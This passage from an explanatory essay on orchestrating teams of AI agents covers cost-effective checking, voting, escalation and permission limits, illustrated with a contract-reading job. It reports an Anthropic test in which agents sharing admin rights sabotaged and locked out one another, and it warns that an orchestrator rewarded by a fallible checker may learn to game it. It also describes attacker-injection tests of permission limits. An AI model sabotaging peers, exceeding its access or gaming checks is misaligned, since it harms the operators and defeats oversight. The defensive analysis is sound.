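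The table gives the share of problems solved when GPT-4.1 did the planning and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini did the work.

| | Questions needing several sources | Hard programming | School mathematics | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 61.2% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Plan without checks | 67.0% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
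| Plan with a general checker | 77.6% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| Plan with the planner's own tests | 78.2% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |

Splitting the school problems without checking the parts gave far worse results than giving the cheap model each problem whole. The planner's tests more than made up for that loss, but on olympiad problems the full system was only 0.4 points better than GPT-4.1 alone. Other planners also had mixed results. OpenAI's o3 gained 9.8 points on the olympiad problems by planning for the cheap model, but lost 6.4 on a set of simpler programming exercises.

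The tests missed most of the errors that remained. The final answer was wrong on 58.8% of the olympiad problems, and wrong results had passed the tests on 55.4%.

### Where to spend the next call

At any point, the orchestrator can buy another reading, a check or a person's time. A sensible rule is to buy whatever reduces expected loss the most per dollar. Suppose a reading costs 10 cents, a check costs 2 cents, and a person who is always right costs $10 per contract. After one reading and one check, an amount that the company's checker rejected has a 46% chance of being wrong, and one it accepted has a 1.1% chance. The table compares four next steps.

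| Next step for one contract | Average cost | Expected errors removed | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected: a person reads it | $10.00 | 0.457 | 0.046 |
| Rejected: three fresh readings, then a person unless all three agree | $1.73 | 0.457 | 0.26 |
| Accepted: a second reading, then the previous row's steps if it differs | $0.20 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Accepted: a person reads it | $10.00 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

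The orchestrator should therefore start with fresh readings of the rejected contracts, then reread the accepted ones. If some errors do more harm than others, it should weight each error removed by the loss it would cause.

Aksu proposes a controller that works on one problem at a time and picks the step that raises the log-odds most per unit of cost. This measure is less suitable for choosing between contracts. Multiplying the odds by 19 raises the log-odds by the same amount for any contract, but it removes about 0.41 expected errors from a rejected contract and only 0.01 from an accepted one.

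Deciding when to stop is harder when one error makes the whole job worthless. At the start, the expected value of the 200 readings is 35 cents. Voting on a single contract until one answer is three ahead costs 23 cents more and adds less than 2 cents of expected value, so an orchestrator that looked only one step ahead would stop. But voting on all 200 contracts costs about $47 more and adds about $9,700 of expected value. The orchestrator can rank its next steps by errors removed per dollar, but it should decide whether to continue by comparing complete plans.

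The orchestrator can also leave an item undecided. Suppose each amount triggers its own payment, a wrong payment costs $500 to correct, and leaving a contract undecided costs $10. The orchestrator should accept an amount only if its chance of being wrong is below 10/500, or 2%. Only amounts that have passed the checker meet this threshold. For the total, the company could add up the 198 settled contracts and list the other two separately, which is more useful than a sum that includes two guesses.

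Escalating to a stronger model saves money when the cheap model settles most cases. If a strong model costs $1 per reading, and the orchestrator sends it only the 8.75% of contracts the checker rejects, the average cost is 21 cents per contract. But the strong model never sees the two wrong amounts the checker accepted, so it can't correct them.

Some recent evidence suggests that mixing cheap and strong models can work. Xu and colleagues' system used the strong model only to plan. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, it matched or beat GPT-4.1 working alone on all five sets of problems. Aksu's controller reached its target reliability at a small fraction of the cost of voting alone, but only in simulation.

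*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) treats a related design problem mathematically. It calculates a shadow price for each part of a network of agents, which is how much the network would gain from slightly more spending on that part. The model covers agents that abstain, checkers that give no verdict and messages that get lost, but not confident wrong answers or correlated failures, which cause most of the trouble in the contract job.

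### The contract job from start to finish

Suppose the company tries the cheapest steps first. It has each contract read once and checks every amount. If a contract's amount fails the check, the company buys three new readings of that contract. It accepts the amount they give if all three agree, and otherwise asks a person.

The table shows this arrangement first with independent errors, then with 2% of contracts misleading every worker. In both cases, workers are right 95% of the time and the checker accepts 20% of wrong amounts, including those from misleading contracts.

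| Stage | Calls | Accepted, independent errors | Accepted, 2% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of each contract | 200 | none yet (10 of 200 wrong) | none yet (10 of 200 wrong) |
| A check of each amount | 200 | 182.5, of which 2.0 wrong | 182.5, of which 2.0 wrong |
| Three fresh readings of each rejected contract | 52.5 | 15.0, of which 0.002 wrong | 16.2, of which 3.2 wrong |
| A person reads the rest | 2.5 or 1.3 | 2.5, none wrong | 1.3, none wrong |
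| Whole job | | 200, of which 2.0 wrong | 200, of which 5.2 wrong |

When errors are independent, nearly all the remaining mistakes are amounts that the checker accepted after the first reading. When contracts are misleading, the checker rejects an average of 3.2 of the four misleading amounts, but the fresh readings of each rejected amount all repeat the same wrong figure, so the orchestrator accepts it by vote.

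The company can avoid both problems by changing the order. It first has workers read each contract until one amount leads by three votes. It then checks that amount and sends every rejection to a person.

| Arrangement | Cost, independent | Wrong | Chance all 200 are right | Cost, 2% misleading | Wrong | Chance all 200 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | $67 | 0.03 | 0.97 | $64 | 4.0 | 0.017 |
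| Check, then votes on rejections | $54 | 2.0 | 0.13 | $42 | 5.2 | 0.005 |
| Votes, then check, then a person | $171 | 0.006 | 0.99 | $198 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

More than half the cost of the last arrangement goes to the person, who reads 10 to 13 contracts. The arrangement is still worth paying for if a correct total is worth $10,000. Compared with votes alone, it adds about $230 of expected value for $104 when errors are independent, and about $4,300 for $134 with misleading contracts.

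That gain disappears if the wording that misleads the workers also misleads the checker. The checker then accepts all four wrong amounts, and the chance of an error-free total falls back to about 0.018. Checking the amounts against the suppliers' invoices reduces this risk.

### When one agent is enough

All these arrangements make sense only if the job is worth dividing. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends starting with one agent, because several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for an equivalent task. Each agent needs its own copy of the background, and each handover requires messages and summaries. Some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well.

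Anthropic finds that several agents consistently do better than one when irrelevant material would crowd a single agent's context, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when separate agents can specialise in different tools or instructions. Reading 200 contracts fits the first two situations. Splitting one contract among an agent that finds the clause, another that works out the tax and a third that writes the answer probably wouldn't help. When Anthropic divided software work by role like this, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

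#### A comparison across 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The current version covers 260 configurations across six sets of tasks and nine models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In independent teams, a program joined the agents' outputs. Central teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams used both an orchestrator and debate. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

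| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (central) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (central) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |
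| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |

The average change was −0.3%. Financial questions divided naturally into filings, news and operations, which agents could research separately. Making an object in Minecraft often took three short steps in a row, and the teams assigned agents to look up things every agent could already see.

Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so the study shows what happens when an orchestrator divides a fixed budget. A company willing to pay for 3 to 10 times as many tokens might see better results from a team.

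Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, and call this their most robust finding. The rule matched 94% of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks, though with only 20 tasks per configuration. The office tasks in the table are an exception. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the claim suggests. Teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does well, and that effect survives the strictest corrections, but the effect that would show teams losing their advantage is then only suggestive.

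They also found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for central teams. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, central teams on 53.7% and single agents on 53.4%. The amplification figure did not significantly predict success by itself. Nobody compared the independent agents' outputs, so their poor results aren't evidence against voting.

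The statistical model built from all these measurements explains about 37% of the variation in success (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version with only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measuring coordination added little. The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but these came from the same six sets of tasks as the configurations used to build it. An orchestrator with a new kind of job would learn more from trying both arrangements on a small sample than from using this model.

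#### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways teams of agents fail. Their labelling was consistent, with a Cohen's κ of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues use three groups from this taxonomy. In the contract job, an instruction that doesn't mention tax would be a specification failure. If one agent reported amounts before tax and another added them up as if they included it, that would be a misalignment between agents. If a checker approved an amount without opening the file, that would be a verification failure.

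A central orchestrator reduced some of these problems in Kim and colleagues' tests. The rate at which agents left out information they needed was 8.3% in central teams and 24.1% in independent ones. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for central teams, apparently because the hybrid teams' rules were too complicated to follow reliably.

#### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

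In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of ways to organize agents for a job that divides well, finding security holes in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents a shared forum, asked them to review one another's findings, and had a separate agent make the final decision on each finding. With Claude Mythos Preview, these agents found 266 holes using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 holes using 6.5 million tokens.

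The coordinating agents used about 100,000 tokens per hole, and the independent ones about 310,000. But about half of the 266 holes were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code alone. Only 12 holes were found by both methods, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would do well to use both.

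Coordination was much harder when agents had to change the same program. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game, and all the games were bad. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the proposed changes made it into the program, and that share fell most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided the problem by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

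#### Training models to orchestrate

In the game experiment, changing the model had a large effect, but assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. This suggests that training may improve coordination more than instructions do. Some researchers now train orchestrators specifically for the job. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 system in which a "puppeteer" directs the other agents, and report that its gains came from the agents settling into small groups that pass work back and forth.

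Training an orchestrator needs a reward, and if that reward depends on a fallible checker's approval, the orchestrator may learn to prefer workers whose mistakes the checker misses. A stronger orchestrator may also matter less than stronger workers. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, central teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator outperformed those with weak workers and a strong orchestrator in all three model families. For the contracts, a short program can count the votes and add the amounts, so a trained orchestrator would have little to do.

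### Limiting what a worker can change

A wrong amount does little harm while it is only a proposal, so the workers reading contracts should write to a draft, and only the orchestrator should copy accepted amounts into the company's records. Each worker needs permission to open one contract and fill in one row, but doesn't need access to the bank account or other workers' rows.

In an Anthropic test without such limits, three copies of a model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, on a shared machine where they all had administrator rights. None was told about the others. With every model tested, the agents began sabotaging one another, disabling accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but some of those agents had locked the others out first.

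In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proposes permissions that can only shrink as work passes from a person to an orchestrator and on to its workers. Each worker gets only the permissions that its role allows and the agent above it has. Budgets for spending and irreversible actions shrink in the same way. Software outside the model enforces the limits, so the model can't override them.

The system also blocks dangerous combinations of actions. A worker might have good reasons to read confidential contracts and to send email, but once it has read a contract, the software can block it from emailing anyone outside the company. Muruaga tested this by inserting harmful actions directly into agents' runs, as if an attacker had already taken control of the model. On one set of tests, the success rate of attempts to leak data fell from 75–100% to zero. The limits also blocked some legitimate work,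 lowering the agents' task success rate by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

Permissions can't stop a worker from doing its permitted job badly. A reader allowed to fill in the row for contract 63 can still wrongly enter 48,000, so the orchestrator has to check the amount.

### When the orchestrator is wrong

The three agents came into conflict because whoever set up the job gave them incompatible instructions. An orchestrator can make similar mistakes, which can affect every subtask at once. If it has a 3% chance of misunderstanding what the company means by "amount due", the chance of a correct total can't exceed 97%, no matter how many readings it collects.

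Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends heavily on its planner, which writes both the instructions and the tests. If the planner leaves out tax, the tests will accept pre-tax amounts and the error won't trigger a new plan. The company could have a second model, preferably from another developer, write its own tests from the original request. A person could then settle any differences between the two sets of tests before the work starts.

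Other mistakes are easier to catch. The orchestrator might leave out a contract, count one twice or use an amount it had rejected. An ordinary program can check that the final list contains each of the 200 contracts exactly once and that every amount was recorded as accepted. The company can also compare the total with a figure from its accounts that the orchestrator did not help produce.

The orchestrator needs limits on its authority too. If it can accept an amount and also pay it, one wrong decision can send money to a supplier. A separate program should make the payments, reject any amount without a record of acceptance, and require a person's approval for large payments.
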